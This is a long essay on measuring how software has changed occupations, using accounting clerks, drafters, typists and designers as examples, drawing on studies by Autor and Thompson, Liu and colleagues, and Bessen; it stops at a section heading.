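Businesses grew in number and size during these decades, and growing businesses need more accounts whatever software they use. Comparing an occupation with the whole workforce allows for some of that growth, but a different comparison group can reverse the conclusion. In the household survey, the number of accountants rose by 46% between 1983 and 1998, faster than the 30% rise for all workers. But management-related occupations, the survey's category of business jobs that includes accountants, grew by 58%, and the number of financial managers almost doubled.

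Regulation added work too. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies report on their internal financial controls and have auditors examine them. Such a law raises demand for accountants and auditors but does little for clerks, so it widens the gap between the two occupations just as software would. The careers publisher Vault's *Industry Outlook* still lists growing regulatory requirements among the reasons for hiring specialists. An analyst can't separate the two causes using job counts alone, but could look at countries that adopted the same software without the same law.

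Outsourcing within the country has little effect on the occupational count, because a clerk who moves from a manufacturer's back office to a bookkeeping firm is still counted as a clerk. Accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms employ 97,770 of these clerks, about 6% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Outsourcing does distort industry figures. Employment in accounting and bookkeeping firms peaked at 968,700 in 2007 and was 926,500 at the end of 2009, according to CPA Trendlines' *Accounting Loses 2,600 Jobs in December* (2010). That total includes receptionists and partners and omits accountants in company finance departments, so it is a poor measure of how many clerks or accountants there are. Clerical jobs sent abroad disappear from the American count, where they look the same as jobs lost to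 automation.

Changes in job titles and official codes also make the decline harder to measure. In 1995 the household survey counted 428,000 payroll clerks, billing clerks and billing-machine operators separately from bookkeeping clerks. Including them raises that year's number of clerks by a quarter. The bureau noted in 2004 that computers had allowed bookkeeping clerks to take on payroll and billing, so some of these jobs may have merged into bookkeeping and hidden part of its decline.

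In January 2003 the household survey adopted new occupation codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* describes the result as a "complete break in comparability", and the bureau rebuilt the earlier figures only for broad groups. The survey found 1.6 million accountants in 1998 and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, 1.6 million again in the early 2020s. Anyone who joined the old series to the new one could conclude that the profession had not grown in a quarter of a century, although the job count rose by 60% between 1995 and 2024.

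Combining figures from one survey that were processed in two different ways is just as risky. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* reports 1.17 million clerks in 2024 from the census survey, up from the 1.11 million that Autor and Thompson found for 2018. The job count fell over roughly the same years. The apparent rise is most likely because Autor and Thompson regrouped the occupations to match those of 1980.

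Some clerks became accountants, so the same person could count as a loss to one occupation and a gain to the other. The bureau lists this as a normal promotion for clerks with enough experience and education. In 2004 it also observed that "full-charge" bookkeepers, who keep a company's entire books, were doing much of the work of accountants. In the household survey, the number of accountants grew by about 511,000 between 1983 and 1998. Women made up the whole net increase, while the number of men stayed at about 676,000. Because more than nine in ten clerks were women, large-scale promotion would produce this pattern. But women's share rose by about 15 percentage points across the other management-related occupations, compared with 19.5 points among accountants, so much of the change probably reflects more women entering business jobs of every kind. Only records that follow the same people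 from year to year could show how many clerks became accountants.

A falling count can also mean that fewer people want the job. Fortune (2022) cited an analysis that found 17% fewer employed accountants and auditors in 2021 than at the 2019 peak, while just as many companies were trying to hire them. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22% of American undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021. If employers are short of accountants, a fall in the number employed is not evidence of substitution. The two main series also differ on the recent trend. The job count grew by 9% between 2021 and 2024.

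### A procedure

Anyone judging a new technology can make these choices in the following order, and should write them down before looking at the results.

1. **Occupation.** Start from the task the software does, and list every official occupation whose members spend much of their time on it, including neighbouring titles such as payroll clerk. Then list the occupation most likely to inherit the work. Track each one separately and also track their sum, because the sum is less sensitive to changes of title.

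2. **Base year.** Use the last year before the tool was on sale in quantity. For the spreadsheet that is 1979 or 1980, and for integrated accounting packages it is around 1990. Collect at least five earlier years as well, to see whether the occupation was already growing or shrinking. Then repeat the calculation from a base a few years later. If the direction changes, report both answers.

3. **Series.** Choose a single source that used the same codes throughout, and note whether it counts people or jobs. If the codes changed, stop at the break or find a version that somebody has rebuilt on one set of codes. Check the result against a second source. When the two disagree about direction, as they did for accountants in 1995, the honest verdict is that the question is still open.

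4. **Comparison group.** Compare the occupation with all workers, and also with a group that shares its customers and its business cycle but uses the tool less. For accounting clerks that might be other administrative staff, and for accountants other business professionals, although by the 1990s few office workers made no use of spreadsheets.

5. **Date of the next check.** Set the year for repeating the exercise in advance. The job count for clerks and accountants showed nothing unusual in 1995, and a check every five years would have caught the split by 2000.

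## Sorting the tasks software takes from those it leaves

After deciding which workers to count, and from which year, an analyst lists the tasks those workers do and marks the ones the new software could do or speed up. The marked share is the occupation's exposure. Many published rankings of jobs at risk use only this share, although it has a mixed record as a guide. Autor and Thompson tested it on American occupations by identifying the routine tasks in the government's 1977 task lists, meaning those that follow explicit rules and so suit a computer. Among occupations in the same broad field, those with a larger share of routine tasks had slower pay growth up to 2018, but the share did not predict how many jobs they gained or lost.

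An analyst can learn more from the same list by asking how much training the marked tasks need compared with the rest, and whether they are concentrated in one part of the job or spread throughout it.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks by the expertise they require, on a scale from 0 to 1, and places every worker on the same scale. A worker at 0.6 can do only tasks rated 0.6 or lower. Some tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, need no training. Each occupation combines such tasks with others that require training. A worker must be able to do every task that a machine does not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

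In the model, software automates the tasks lowest on the scale first. If an occupation's hardest task sits at 0.6 and workers are spread evenly along the scale, only the top 40% of workers qualify for the job while software can do tasks up to 0.4. The software handles the simpler part of their work, so each of them produces more and their pay rises. Once software can do tasks up to 0.6, none of the remaining tasks need training. Anyone can do them, so newcomers arrive and pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no training.

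Autor and Thompson therefore predict that an occupation should end up with better pay and fewer workers if it loses its easy tasks, and with worse pay and more workers if it loses its hard ones.

The model supports the claim about fewer workers less strongly than the rest. Removing easy tasks leaves the hardest task in place, so everyone who qualified before still qualifies. In the model, headcount in such an occupation stays level and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to more workers. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the maximum, which makes a shrinking pool of qualified workers more plausible. A clerk who spends the whole week on difficult reconciliations probably has to be better at them than one who spent most of it adding columns. Still, the model alone does not explain an absolute loss of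 half a million accounting clerks.

Stock and inventory clerks became more numerous but worse paid after 1980, and they are the main example of an occupation losing its hard tasks. They used to check goods against specifications, compile running inventories, compute prices and flag items priced below the government's support level. Computers took over most of the tracking and pricing, leaving mainly physical work. Accounting clerks' work had been just as routine, but they lost the easy tasks instead.

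Easier entry alone cannot explain why the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, because employers also had to want almost a million more of them. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, trace the inventory systems to online retailers such as Amazon, which became the second-largest private employer in the United States. Growing demand for warehouse work would have added clerks regardless of the software, but it would normally have raised their pay. Their pay fell, which is better evidence than the growth in their numbers that the job had become easier to enter.

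A task can also be hard for one worker and easy for another. Autor and Thompson give the example of AI tools that write code. Routine code is the easy part of a senior engineer's job, so losing it leaves more time for design, but it is the most skilled work that junior engineers do. The framework implies higher pay for the seniors, and lower entry-level pay with possibly more entrants for the juniors. Each grade needs its own task inventory, because a combined one would average out these opposite effects.

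### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

Autor and Thompson scored the expertise in thousands of tasks by looking at the words in their official descriptions, so the scores didn't rely on anyone's opinion of the tasks. The government writes these descriptions for job-seekers and mostly avoids jargon, so a rare technical word probably appears because the writer needed it. A word counts as expert if it is uncommon and its field is easy to guess, as with "elasticity". "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it doesn't count because it is used in law, medicine and journalism.

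The frequencies came from a guide to 140,000 words in school and college texts. Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-grade children know, then averaged the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation.

The measure misjudges some tasks. "Mop" scores as expert because few texts mention mops. A physicist's task, "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials", scores as easier than it is because its words are ordinary. Managers' tasks include phrases as vague as "prepare plans", and among managers a higher score went with slightly lower pay. Across all 303 occupations, however, the scores track pay well. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018, and part of that premium remained after controlling for workers' education. For scale, electricians score about 1.3 standard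 deviations above proofreaders.

Autor and Thompson then had to find out which tasks had disappeared. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which lists the 1977 tasks, and its successor O\*NET, which lists those for 2018, almost never describe a task in the same words. Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar tasks lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close neighbour in 2018 and as removed if it didn't. They counted a 2018 task as new if it had no close neighbour in 1977. They set the cut-off for "close" after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

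### What happened to pay and jobs

The estimates below compare occupations within twelve broad fields between 1980 and 2018. Each row holds the other constant.

| Change in an occupation | Pay after inflation | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise up by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| 10% more tasks | +3.3% | +14% |

Adding tasks to an occupation raises both pay and employment, as more demand for its work would. When a job requires more expertise, pay rises and employment falls, as expected if fewer people can do it. The second pattern is the best evidence for the theory, because a simple change in demand would move pay and employment in the same direction.

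But expertise changed very little in most occupations. It rose fastest in clerical and administrative work, by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, or 0.12 over the whole period. The estimates in the table link a rise of that size to about 2% more pay and 6% fewer jobs. Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39%, against roughly 26% for all workers. Expertise alone would explain that gap only if their work had become about 0.6 standard deviations more expert, a little under half the distance from proofreader to electrician. Because the measure is noisy, it probably understates the real changes, but expertise still looks like one of several influences on clerks' pay. Across all occupations, changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the differences in pay growth and about 2% of the differences in employment growth.

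The fall in the number of clerks may also owe something to demand, since firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

The most useful test for early forecasting uses the 1977 task lists. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if computers took over every routine task on its list, then compared the predictions with what had happened by 2018. Pay rose relative to other occupations where the routine tasks had been the easy part of the job, and fell where they had been the hard part. The predicted changes in expertise had no detectable relation to the number of jobs until Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations whose employment had collapsed (telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators). After that, a predicted gain of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with about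 16% fewer jobs.

Dropping them is defensible in a study of how expertise works, because the model assumes that some untrained work always remains for people, and these four occupations did not fit that assumption. A forecaster could not drop them, since nobody knows beforehand which occupations will collapse. The test also leaves out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because every task on their 1977 lists was routine and nothing remained to score. The number of typists halved between 1988 and 2000 while the number of tellers grew, and an analyst using this method could not have distinguished the two. An analyst in 1977 also would not have known that computers would take routine tasks in particular. Autor and the other economists who made that argument famous published it in 2003.

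### Bunched exposure and spread exposure

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technology and Labor Markets* that automation's effect on a job depends on how the lost work is spread across its tasks, as well as on how much is lost, because workers can move their time to other tasks. The automatic telephone exchange applied to all of an operator's tasks, so operators had no other tasks to move to. A tool that files expense reports takes one chore from an academic economist, who then has more time for research.

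Leaving aside gains that spread from the rest of the industry, their model comes down to two numbers:

change in employment ≈ −*a* × (average exposure of the tasks) + *b* × (variance of exposure across the tasks)

The variance is zero when software affects every task equally, and it grows as the effect becomes concentrated in a few tasks. The factor *b* is positive, but *a* is positive only if machines replace people in a task more readily than customers respond to the lower price. If customers respond more strongly, even a heavily exposed occupation can grow.

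Suppose two jobs each consist of ten equally valuable tasks, each taking four hours a week. In the first job, new software cuts the value of human work on every task by 30%. In the second, it takes over three tasks completely and cannot do the other seven. Average exposure is 30% in both jobs, but the variance across tasks is 0 in the first and 0.21 in the second. If both workers divided their time as before, the value of a week's work would fall from 100 to 70 in either job.

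The second worker, however, can spend the twelve freed hours on the seven remaining tasks, giving them 43% more time. Under the diminishing returns that Liu and colleagues assume in their simulations, the second worker's week is then worth 100 × √0.7, or about 84. The first worker has no better task to switch to and stays at 70. If the seven untouched tasks also became a fifth more valuable, because they were now the bottleneck for everything else, the second worker would be back at 100.

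### Patents and jobs since 1850

Testing this over a long period requires knowing what people did at work before anyone kept official lists. Liu and colleagues asked a language model with web search to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, and got about fourteen per occupation. They also had a model summarise the invention in each patent. They counted a task as exposed to a patent when the two were closer in meaning than 95% of all task-patent pairs. A task's exposure in a decade is the share of that decade's patents to which it was exposed. They calculated the average and variance of task exposure for each occupation and compared both with employment in the census.

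| One standard deviation more of | Employment after 10 years | Employment after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −12 to −13 points | −21 to −22 points |
| Concentration of exposure | +6 to +7 points | +8 to +13 points |

The figures are percentage points of growth relative to other occupations. Heavily exposed occupations also tend to have their exposure concentrated in certain tasks, so an analyst who looked only at average exposure would find a ten-year loss of 6 to 7 points, about half the true loss for a job with no safe tasks.

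Inventors may target occupations where workers are already scarce, which would distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the exposure they could trace to earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as advances in information storage that later contributed to computing. The results were similar.

The concentration result is less robust than the result for average exposure. It becomes much smaller and less precise once the analysis controls for how manual or cognitive each occupation's work is. Neither effect is clear between 1880 and 1920. Employment growth also varies widely between occupations, with a standard deviation of about 75 points a decade, so these measures explain only a small part of it.

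The effects also built up slowly, growing for about five decades after the patents and then levelling off. At the Brookings discussion of the paper, the economist John Haltiwanger gave the example of the barcode, which was patented in 1952 and took several decades to transform shops. Patents therefore give long advance warning of a change, but they are a poor guide to when it will happen.

Exposure did not always go with falling employment, either. More exposure of manual tasks went with falling employment throughout. Exposure of cognitive tasks went with rising employment from 1910 to 1970 and with falling employment after 1960, once computers could do some cognitive work. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no clear effect in any period. One match links a patent for a calculating machine to accountants' task of preparing financial statements, where the machine may well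 have helped accountants more than it replaced them. Similar wording in a patent and a task does not show whether the technology helps or replaces the worker, so the analyst has to judge each task.

### Older workers lost more

The census does not follow individuals, but researchers can compare, for example, people aged 26 to 45 in an occupation with those aged 36 to 55 in it ten years later. Liu and colleagues found that an additional standard deviation of average exposure reduced the oldest group, aged 46 to 65 at the start, by about 11 points over ten years. The loss was 7 points for the middle group and a statistically insignificant 2 points for those aged 16 to 25. These estimates do not account for concentration. Many of the oldest would have been near retirement anyway, so part of the decline in that group may come from people retiring a few years early.

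Exposed occupations also drew fewer newcomers, and the number of workers aged 16 to 25 fell by about 9 points over ten years. Among people already in the job, concentrated exposure helped the young most, adding about 15 points over ten years, twice the gain of the older groups. That fits the idea that young people switch tasks more easily, although the oldest group gained as much over twenty years.

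Individuals lose less than their occupations do, because people move to other work. In a comment published with the paper, the economist William Kerr cites Swedish research on workers whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter between 1986 and 2013. Their career earnings were about 5% lower than those of similar workers, and about 10% lower if they had started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale.

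### What counts as one task

Any inventory of tasks depends on how finely the analyst divides the job. The second discussant, Christina Patterson, asked a language model for the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most were parts of one activity, connecting calls, which the model put at roughly 80% of the job when she asked for weights. The automatic exchange took over that central activity, but the list of twelve makes it look as if the exchange affected many tasks a little.

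Patterson's point undermines the more optimistic interpretation of the patent results, that employment held up because workers moved their time to other tasks. Exposure may look concentrated mainly when technology takes over peripheral chores. Employment would then hold up because the core of the job was intact, even if workers didn't shift their time at all. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts for a job whose core task AI can do.

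Liu's co-authors replied that a detailed list implicitly gives important tasks more weight, because they appear on it more often. They added that official importance weights had given similar results in a related study. That study, by Menaka Hampole and three of the same economists, used résumés and job postings to track AI's effects on American firms from 2010 to 2020. Demand fell for occupations with high average exposure to AI, though concentrated exposure offset some of the loss. This supports the patent results with much finer data, but the confirmation isn't fully independent, because the two studies share three authors and a model. The study also ends before chatbots reached offices.

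For a single occupation, it is simple to record how many hours a week each task takes, merge tasks that nobody would do separately, and calculate exposure from the hours. Official task lists need checking against current work because they go out of date. The 1977 dictionary, for example, was an edition of one first published in 1939, and later editions kept much of the older material.

Even a careful list of tasks omits some threats. Kerr points out that the inventions that matter most to coal miners are solar panels and batteries, which do none of a miner's tasks. He also describes a device that lets technicians operate hospital scanners remotely. It removes no task, but a technician who used to wait beside one machine can now run several. The list should therefore include waiting time, and the analyst should ask what customers could buy instead.

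### When the two readings disagree

Judging a job by expertise can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by concentration. The table compares the two. In it, "hold up" is relative to a job with the same exposure spread evenly across its tasks.

| What the software takes | Forecast from expertise | Forecast from concentration |
|---|---|---|
| A few easy tasks | Higher pay, fewer workers | Pay and jobs hold up |
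| A few hard tasks | Lower pay, more workers | Pay and jobs hold up |
| Part of every task | Little change | Pay and jobs both suffer |

When software takes a few easy tasks, pay will probably hold up, but headcount could rise or fall. Accounting clerks belong in that row, and their numbers grew until some time in the 1990s, then fell. When software takes a few hard tasks, an analyst can forecast headcount more confidently than pay. The pay forecasts based on concentration come only from the model, because Liu and colleagues tested only employment.

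### A moving boundary

Liu and colleagues also used their model to project the effect of AI over the next decade. They assumed that AI can do all cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn, is half as effective on those that take one to five years, and cannot do the rest. Under these assumptions, about a third of all tasks are exposed to AI. They also assumed that AI gets cheaper by 14% a year, as computers did.

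On these assumptions, demand for the most educated fifth of occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated fifth. Between 1910 and 2020, technology favoured the most educated by about 1.1 points a year. Clerical and technical jobs lose 0.85% a year relative to mid-wage manual jobs such as construction and transport, managers lose 0.59%, and sales and professional jobs lose 0.29%. The loss for sales and professional jobs nearly tripled, to 0.82%, when the economists replaced their own exposure scores with widely used ratings of what language models can do, so the forecast is a rough guide at best. The model also contains no new tasks, and it compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether total employment will rise or fall.

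The assumption about training time may fail first, because it treats the limit of what AI can do as fixed. Anthropic's June 2026 report already described use of its models shifting from conversation to long tasks that the models carry out alone. Kerr adds that engineers are linking AI to robots, which could let AI do the manual jobs that gain in this projection too.

In chess and Go, teams of a person and a program briefly beat both people and programs playing alone. The programs then improved until the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may be happening in customer service. They also expect warehouse work to change direction. Amazon is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and if robots take over the lifting and stocking, warehouse jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

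The table shows what happens to the invented job with ten tasks as the software improves. The last column shows how much the remaining tasks would have to rise in value to bring the worker's week back to 100.

| Tasks the software does | Average exposure | Variance | Value of the worker's week | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 0.21 | 84 | 20% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.24 | 63 | 58% |
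| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 32 | 216% |

Concentration is highest when software does half the job and falls after that, so the protection weakens just as average exposure becomes severe. A single remaining task can become very valuable if everything else depends on it, but its value also makes it the most attractive task to automate. Kerr's example is a warehouse where people do only the final step. Automating that step saves their wages and lets the owner change the building's location and layout, since nobody needs to walk through it.

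The inventory therefore needs another column for the reason software does not yet do each remaining task. Some reasons may last for years, such as a law that requires a licensed person's signature or a patient's wish to have a nurse in the room. If the only reason is that the software still makes too many mistakes, the analyst should count the task as exposed in a five-year forecast and check it again whenever a new version comes out.

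## Finding out who does the work afterwards: drafters, typists and designers

When a program takes over a task, someone still has to start it, supply the inputs and check the result, and that person may belong to a different occupation. An engineer who can produce a finished drawing while designing a part has little reason to send a sketch to a drafter, even if no machine could do the drafter's whole job. So after marking the exposed tasks, an analyst should ask who is likely to operate the tool for each one, a question design offices have dealt with for about forty years.

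### Drawing by hand, on a screen and from a model

Before computer-aided design, an engineer or architect worked out what to build and made a rough sketch. A drafter turned it into an exact drawing, adding dimensions, materials and standard details such as the number of fasteners. Someone checked the drawing against the calculations and the other drawings, and the drafter made corrections. The office sent copies to the workshop or building site. If the designer moved a wall late in the project, the drafter had to erase and redraw it on every sheet where it appeared.

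CAD removed most of the redrawing and copying. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2004 career guide, drafters stored drawings as files, revised them easily and quickly prepared variations of a design. CAD was nearly universal by then. The bureau stressed that people who drew with CAD were still drafters and needed a drafter's knowledge, but it also noted that architects and engineers were using the software themselves.

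With building information modelling (BIM), designers build one three-dimensional model of the building and the software produces the plans and sections from it, so moving a wall in the model moves it in every view. The 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* described BIM as just coming into use. BIM let drafting and design go on at the same time, and it created the new task of building and maintaining the database behind the model.

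### Why a faster tool can first help drafters and then replace them

Firms employed drafters because an engineer's hour costs more than a drafter's. In 2025 the median mechanical engineer earned about $50 an hour and the median mechanical drafter about $34. But handing work over also costs money, because the engineer has to explain the sketch, check the drawing and send it back for correction.

Suppose a drawing takes a drafter ten hours by hand and would take an engineer fifteen, and that explaining and checking it take three hours of the engineer's time however fast the drafter works. These hours are hypothetical, but the pay figures are real.

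| Speed of drawing | Drafter draws, engineer explains and checks | Engineer draws alone |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $340 + $150 = $490 | $750 |
| Twice as fast | $170 + $150 = $320 | $375 |
| Four times as fast | $85 + $150 = $235 | $188 |

When the tool doubles drawing speed, the firm still does better with the drafter, who now turns out twice as many drawings. Beyond about 2.7 times the original speed, the firm does better if the engineer draws alone. The tool speeds up both people equally in this example, but the work moves to the engineer because explaining and checking still take three hours, which make up a growing share of the cost.

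The arithmetic leaves out the engineer's other work. An engineer with profitable designs waiting should keep handing over drawings for longer than these figures suggest. The arithmetic still shows how an early boom in jobs for CAD operators could be followed by a decline.

### Drafters from 1995 to 2025

The United States had about 315,000 drafters in 1995 and 216,000 in 2002, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new occupational classification in between, so the difference does not measure jobs lost. The early counts under the new classification are also hard to compare with later ones. The 2002 breakdown had no group for miscellaneous drafters, while the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* put 22,620 people in one. The bureau's 2008 summary for students gave 253,000 drafters for 2006, and some of the rise since 2002 probably comes from the extra group.

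*Drafting Technology*, an Athens Technical College course catalogue that reprints national job figures, lists 251,900 drafters in 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 205,100 in 2010, a loss of 19% in two years. Drafters depend heavily on construction and manufacturing, which had both just been through a severe recession, but the jobs did not come back when it ended. Later editions of the catalogue list 199,800 drafters in 2012 and 200,900 in 2019. The 2026 edition of the bureau's *Drafters* gives the latest count, 180,200 in 2025, and the bureau expects 1% growth by 2035.

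The total hides a split between specialties.

| Drafters | 2010 | Forecast for 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 92,700 | 95,700 | 104,100 |
| Mechanical | 67,400 | 74,900 | 42,100 |
| Electrical and electronics | 29,200 | 30,800 | 18,900 |
| All other | 15,800 | 15,200 | 15,200 |
| Total | 205,100 | 216,500 | 180,200 |

The bureau expected mechanical drafters to do best, but they lost more than a third of their jobs. It had described the mechanism correctly in 2012, when it wrote that easier and more powerful CAD would let other professionals do many tasks "previously done only by drafters", and that this would curb demand in every specialty. It still forecast 6% growth overall. Evidently, a forecaster can identify who will take over the work without knowing how much of it will move, or when.

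CAD explains only part of the decline in mechanical drafting jobs. Most mechanical drafters worked in shrinking or slow-growing manufacturing industries, and the bureau expected some drafting to move to countries with lower wages. Architectural and civil drafters work on projects that are harder to send abroad. The bureau now also says that firms use them more in the early stages of design, which may better explain why their jobs have survived.

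Engineers and architects are doing better, but their growth is modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 123,600 architects in 2024 and forecasts 4% growth by 2034 (*Architects*). It counted 368,900 civil engineers and forecasts 5% growth (*Civil Engineers*). Engineering offered few new jobs to move into in the 1990s. Engineers gained only 33,000 jobs between 1988 and 1998 because defence spending fell, according to Braddock (1999), *Occupational employment projections to 2008*.

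Drafters' pay held up better than their employment. Between 2010 and 2025 their median pay rose 42%, slightly less than consumer prices but more than median pay for architects (37%) or mechanical engineers (33%). Pay rose 51% at the bottom of the occupation and 37% at the top, which is roughly what one would expect if the simplest drafting jobs disappeared first. In 2004 the bureau had predicted that wider use of CAD would limit demand for less skilled drafters.

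### Typists, typesetters and chip layout

Word processing went through the same two stages as CAD. At first it was a specialist's job, and "word processor" named an occupation as well as a machine. Then personal computers reached managers' desks. While typists were losing half their jobs, the number of executives and managers, who increasingly typed for themselves, rose from 12.3 million in 1988 to 14.8 million in 1998, according to Braddock. They typed as they composed, and nobody recorded it as typing work.

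In publishing, the work moved to designers. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes the old procedure, in which a designer drew a page, typesetters and compositors pasted it up, and the designer marked corrections for the typesetters to make. Desktop publishing software let designers make the changes themselves on screen and see the result at once. In 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that typesetting machine operators would lose 60% of their jobs in ten years, the steepest decline it forecast for any of more than 500 occupations. The number of designers of all kinds had grown by more than half between 1984 and 1995, though that group includes people who had nothing to do with printing.

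Chip design followed a similar path, but the official figures are much less useful because they don't count chip workers separately. Layout designers used to draw the shapes of transistors and wires layer by layer. From the 1980s, engineers increasingly described in code what a digital circuit should do, and software chose the components, placed them and routed the wires. Specialists still lay out many analogue circuits by hand. The nearest official group to layout designers, electrical and electronics drafters, lost 35% of its jobs between 2010 and 2025, but it also includes people who draw wiring plans for buildings. Chip engineers are likewise counted with other electrical and electronics engineers. Median pay for that whole group rose 43% over those years, to $125,040, which suggests only that employers still wanted the engineers. Asking chip companies how many layout staff they assign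 to each project would be a better way to study the change.

The groups that took over grew by different amounts, but in each of these occupations the work went to the people who had been giving the instructions. They already knew what the result should look like, and stood to save the most time by no longer explaining it.

### Bessen's study of computer use

Bessen tested whether this happens across the whole economy. He used the census for 1980, 1990 and 2000 and its successor survey for 2013, and followed 317 occupations in 243 industries. For computer use he relied on a household survey that asked people six times between 1984 and 2003 whether they used a computer directly at work. His main equation was:

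yearly growth in an occupation's hours = *α* × (share of the occupation using computers) + *β* × (computer use in its industry, weighted by pay) + other factors

A positive *α* means that occupations grow faster when their own members use computers, and a negative *β* means that they grow more slowly when more people around them use computers. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

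| Version | *α* (own use) | *β* (industry's use) | Net effect at average use, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +1.19 (0.23) | −0.80 (0.60) | +0.11 (0.21) |
| Allowing for jobs that could move abroad | +2.39 (0.23) | −0.91 (0.47) | +0.45 (0.17) |
| Also allowing for differences between major industries | +1.64 (0.13) | −1.18 (0.60) | +0.13 (0.20) |

On the middle row's estimates, in an industry where average computer use is 50%, an occupation in which nobody uses a computer shrinks by about 0.46% a year relative to the same occupation in an industry without computers. Over the 33 years of the study, that would leave it about 14% smaller than its counterpart. An occupation in which everybody uses a computer grows by about 1.9% a year on the same comparison.

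The evidence is strong for *α* but weaker for *β*. All three estimates of *β* are negative, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. Bessen also had to drop 24 occupations that did not appear in every census. These may have included some of the worst declines, though they made up less than 3% of the workforce. He found that computer use predicted later growth, while growth did not predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that growing occupations simply bought more computers, but he does not treat it as proof that computers caused the growth.

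The net effect on total hours was small but uneven across occupations. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 17% of workers used computers, and the net effect was a loss of 0.43% a year. In the highest-paid quarter, 70% used them, and the net effect was a gain. Bessen's explanation is that saving an hour of work is worth more when the worker is paid more. An accountant and a file clerk may both do routine sums, but a software company has more to gain from selling to the accountant. The people best placed to take over a junior colleague's work therefore tend to get the tool first.

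In his theory, that hurts the junior colleague only if employers can shift tasks between occupations more easily than customers increase their purchases.

Almost all drafters used computers by 2004, which would have pointed to growth based on these results. But engineers and architects had computers too, and the total number of drafters fell. Analysts will learn little about an occupation's prospects if they check only whether it has adopted a new tool, because use in neighbouring occupations matters as well.

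Complete automation of an occupation is much rarer than this kind of transfer. Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

### Four signals and when they appeared

| Signal | When it was readable for CAD | How it could have misled |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the software licences | Roughly from 1984, through surveys of computer use; plainly by 2004 | Drafters were heavy users too |
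| Which job adverts ask for the skill | By about 2004, when employers could expect it of engineers and architects | Early demand for CAD operators looked like a new career |
| Support staff per professional | Around 2000 | It looked normal in 1995 |
| Places on training courses for the support job | After 2010 | Colleges replace retiring workers even in a shrinking trade |

The most direct evidence is a list of who in a firm is licensed to use the program, sorted by job title. Early CAD systems were so expensive that firms gave them to specialists and kept the machines busy. Cheaper programs for personal computers, such as AutoCAD from 1982, made it practical to put one on an engineer's desk. An outsider could not have seen vendors' customer lists, but could have phoned ten engineering firms and asked. Only licences that allow editing should count, because many engineers had software that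 could only open other people's drawings.

The census-linked survey that Bessen used was a free substitute, but its question covered computer use in general, so engineers doing calculations gave the same answer as engineers drawing parts.

When skill with a tool appears in job adverts for the support job, it shows that employers want specialists in the tool, while the same skill in adverts for the professional's job suggests that they expect professionals to use it themselves. In 2004 the bureau told would-be drafters that opportunities would be best for people with considerable CAD experience. This was sensible advice about competing for a drafting job but a poor guide to how many such jobs there would be. An analyst should compare the two groups of adverts and watch for when "CAD operator" stops being a separate title.

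Drafters' share of industry staff was close to the bureau's forecast in 1995 but well below it by 2000, so someone checking every few years would have seen the shortfall several years before the steep fall of 2008 to 2010. Total staff numbers for architects' offices are easy to find, since FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, has yearly job counts for architectural services going back to 1987. But drafters' share also falls when a firm contracts out its drawings, at home or abroad, so the analyst should ask about subcontractors before blaming software.

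**Courses** are the slowest of the four to change. Athens Technical College told students that drafting jobs would grow by 4% between 2008 and 2018. By 2019 there were 20% fewer than in 2008, and the college still listed the programme. Keeping it may be reasonable, because the bureau expects about 14,400 openings a year as drafters retire or change jobs. Enrolment will probably change before the list of courses does, though it also rises and falls with local building work.

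In 2004 an analyst could also have found evidence for the opposite conclusion. The bureau reported that drafters were "beginning to break out of the traditional drafting role" and doing work that had belonged to engineers and architects. If more work had moved to drafters than away from them, CAD would have enlarged the occupation. Licensing law was one reason to doubt this. Every state requires architects to hold a licence, and a licensed architect signs and seals the final plans, whereas certification for drafters is optional, so architects could do their own drawing but drafters could not approve the plans. Drafters were paid less, however, which was a reason to give them more of the work. Which effect was larger depended on how quickly the software cut the time needed to draw.

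### When managers and clients write their own drafts

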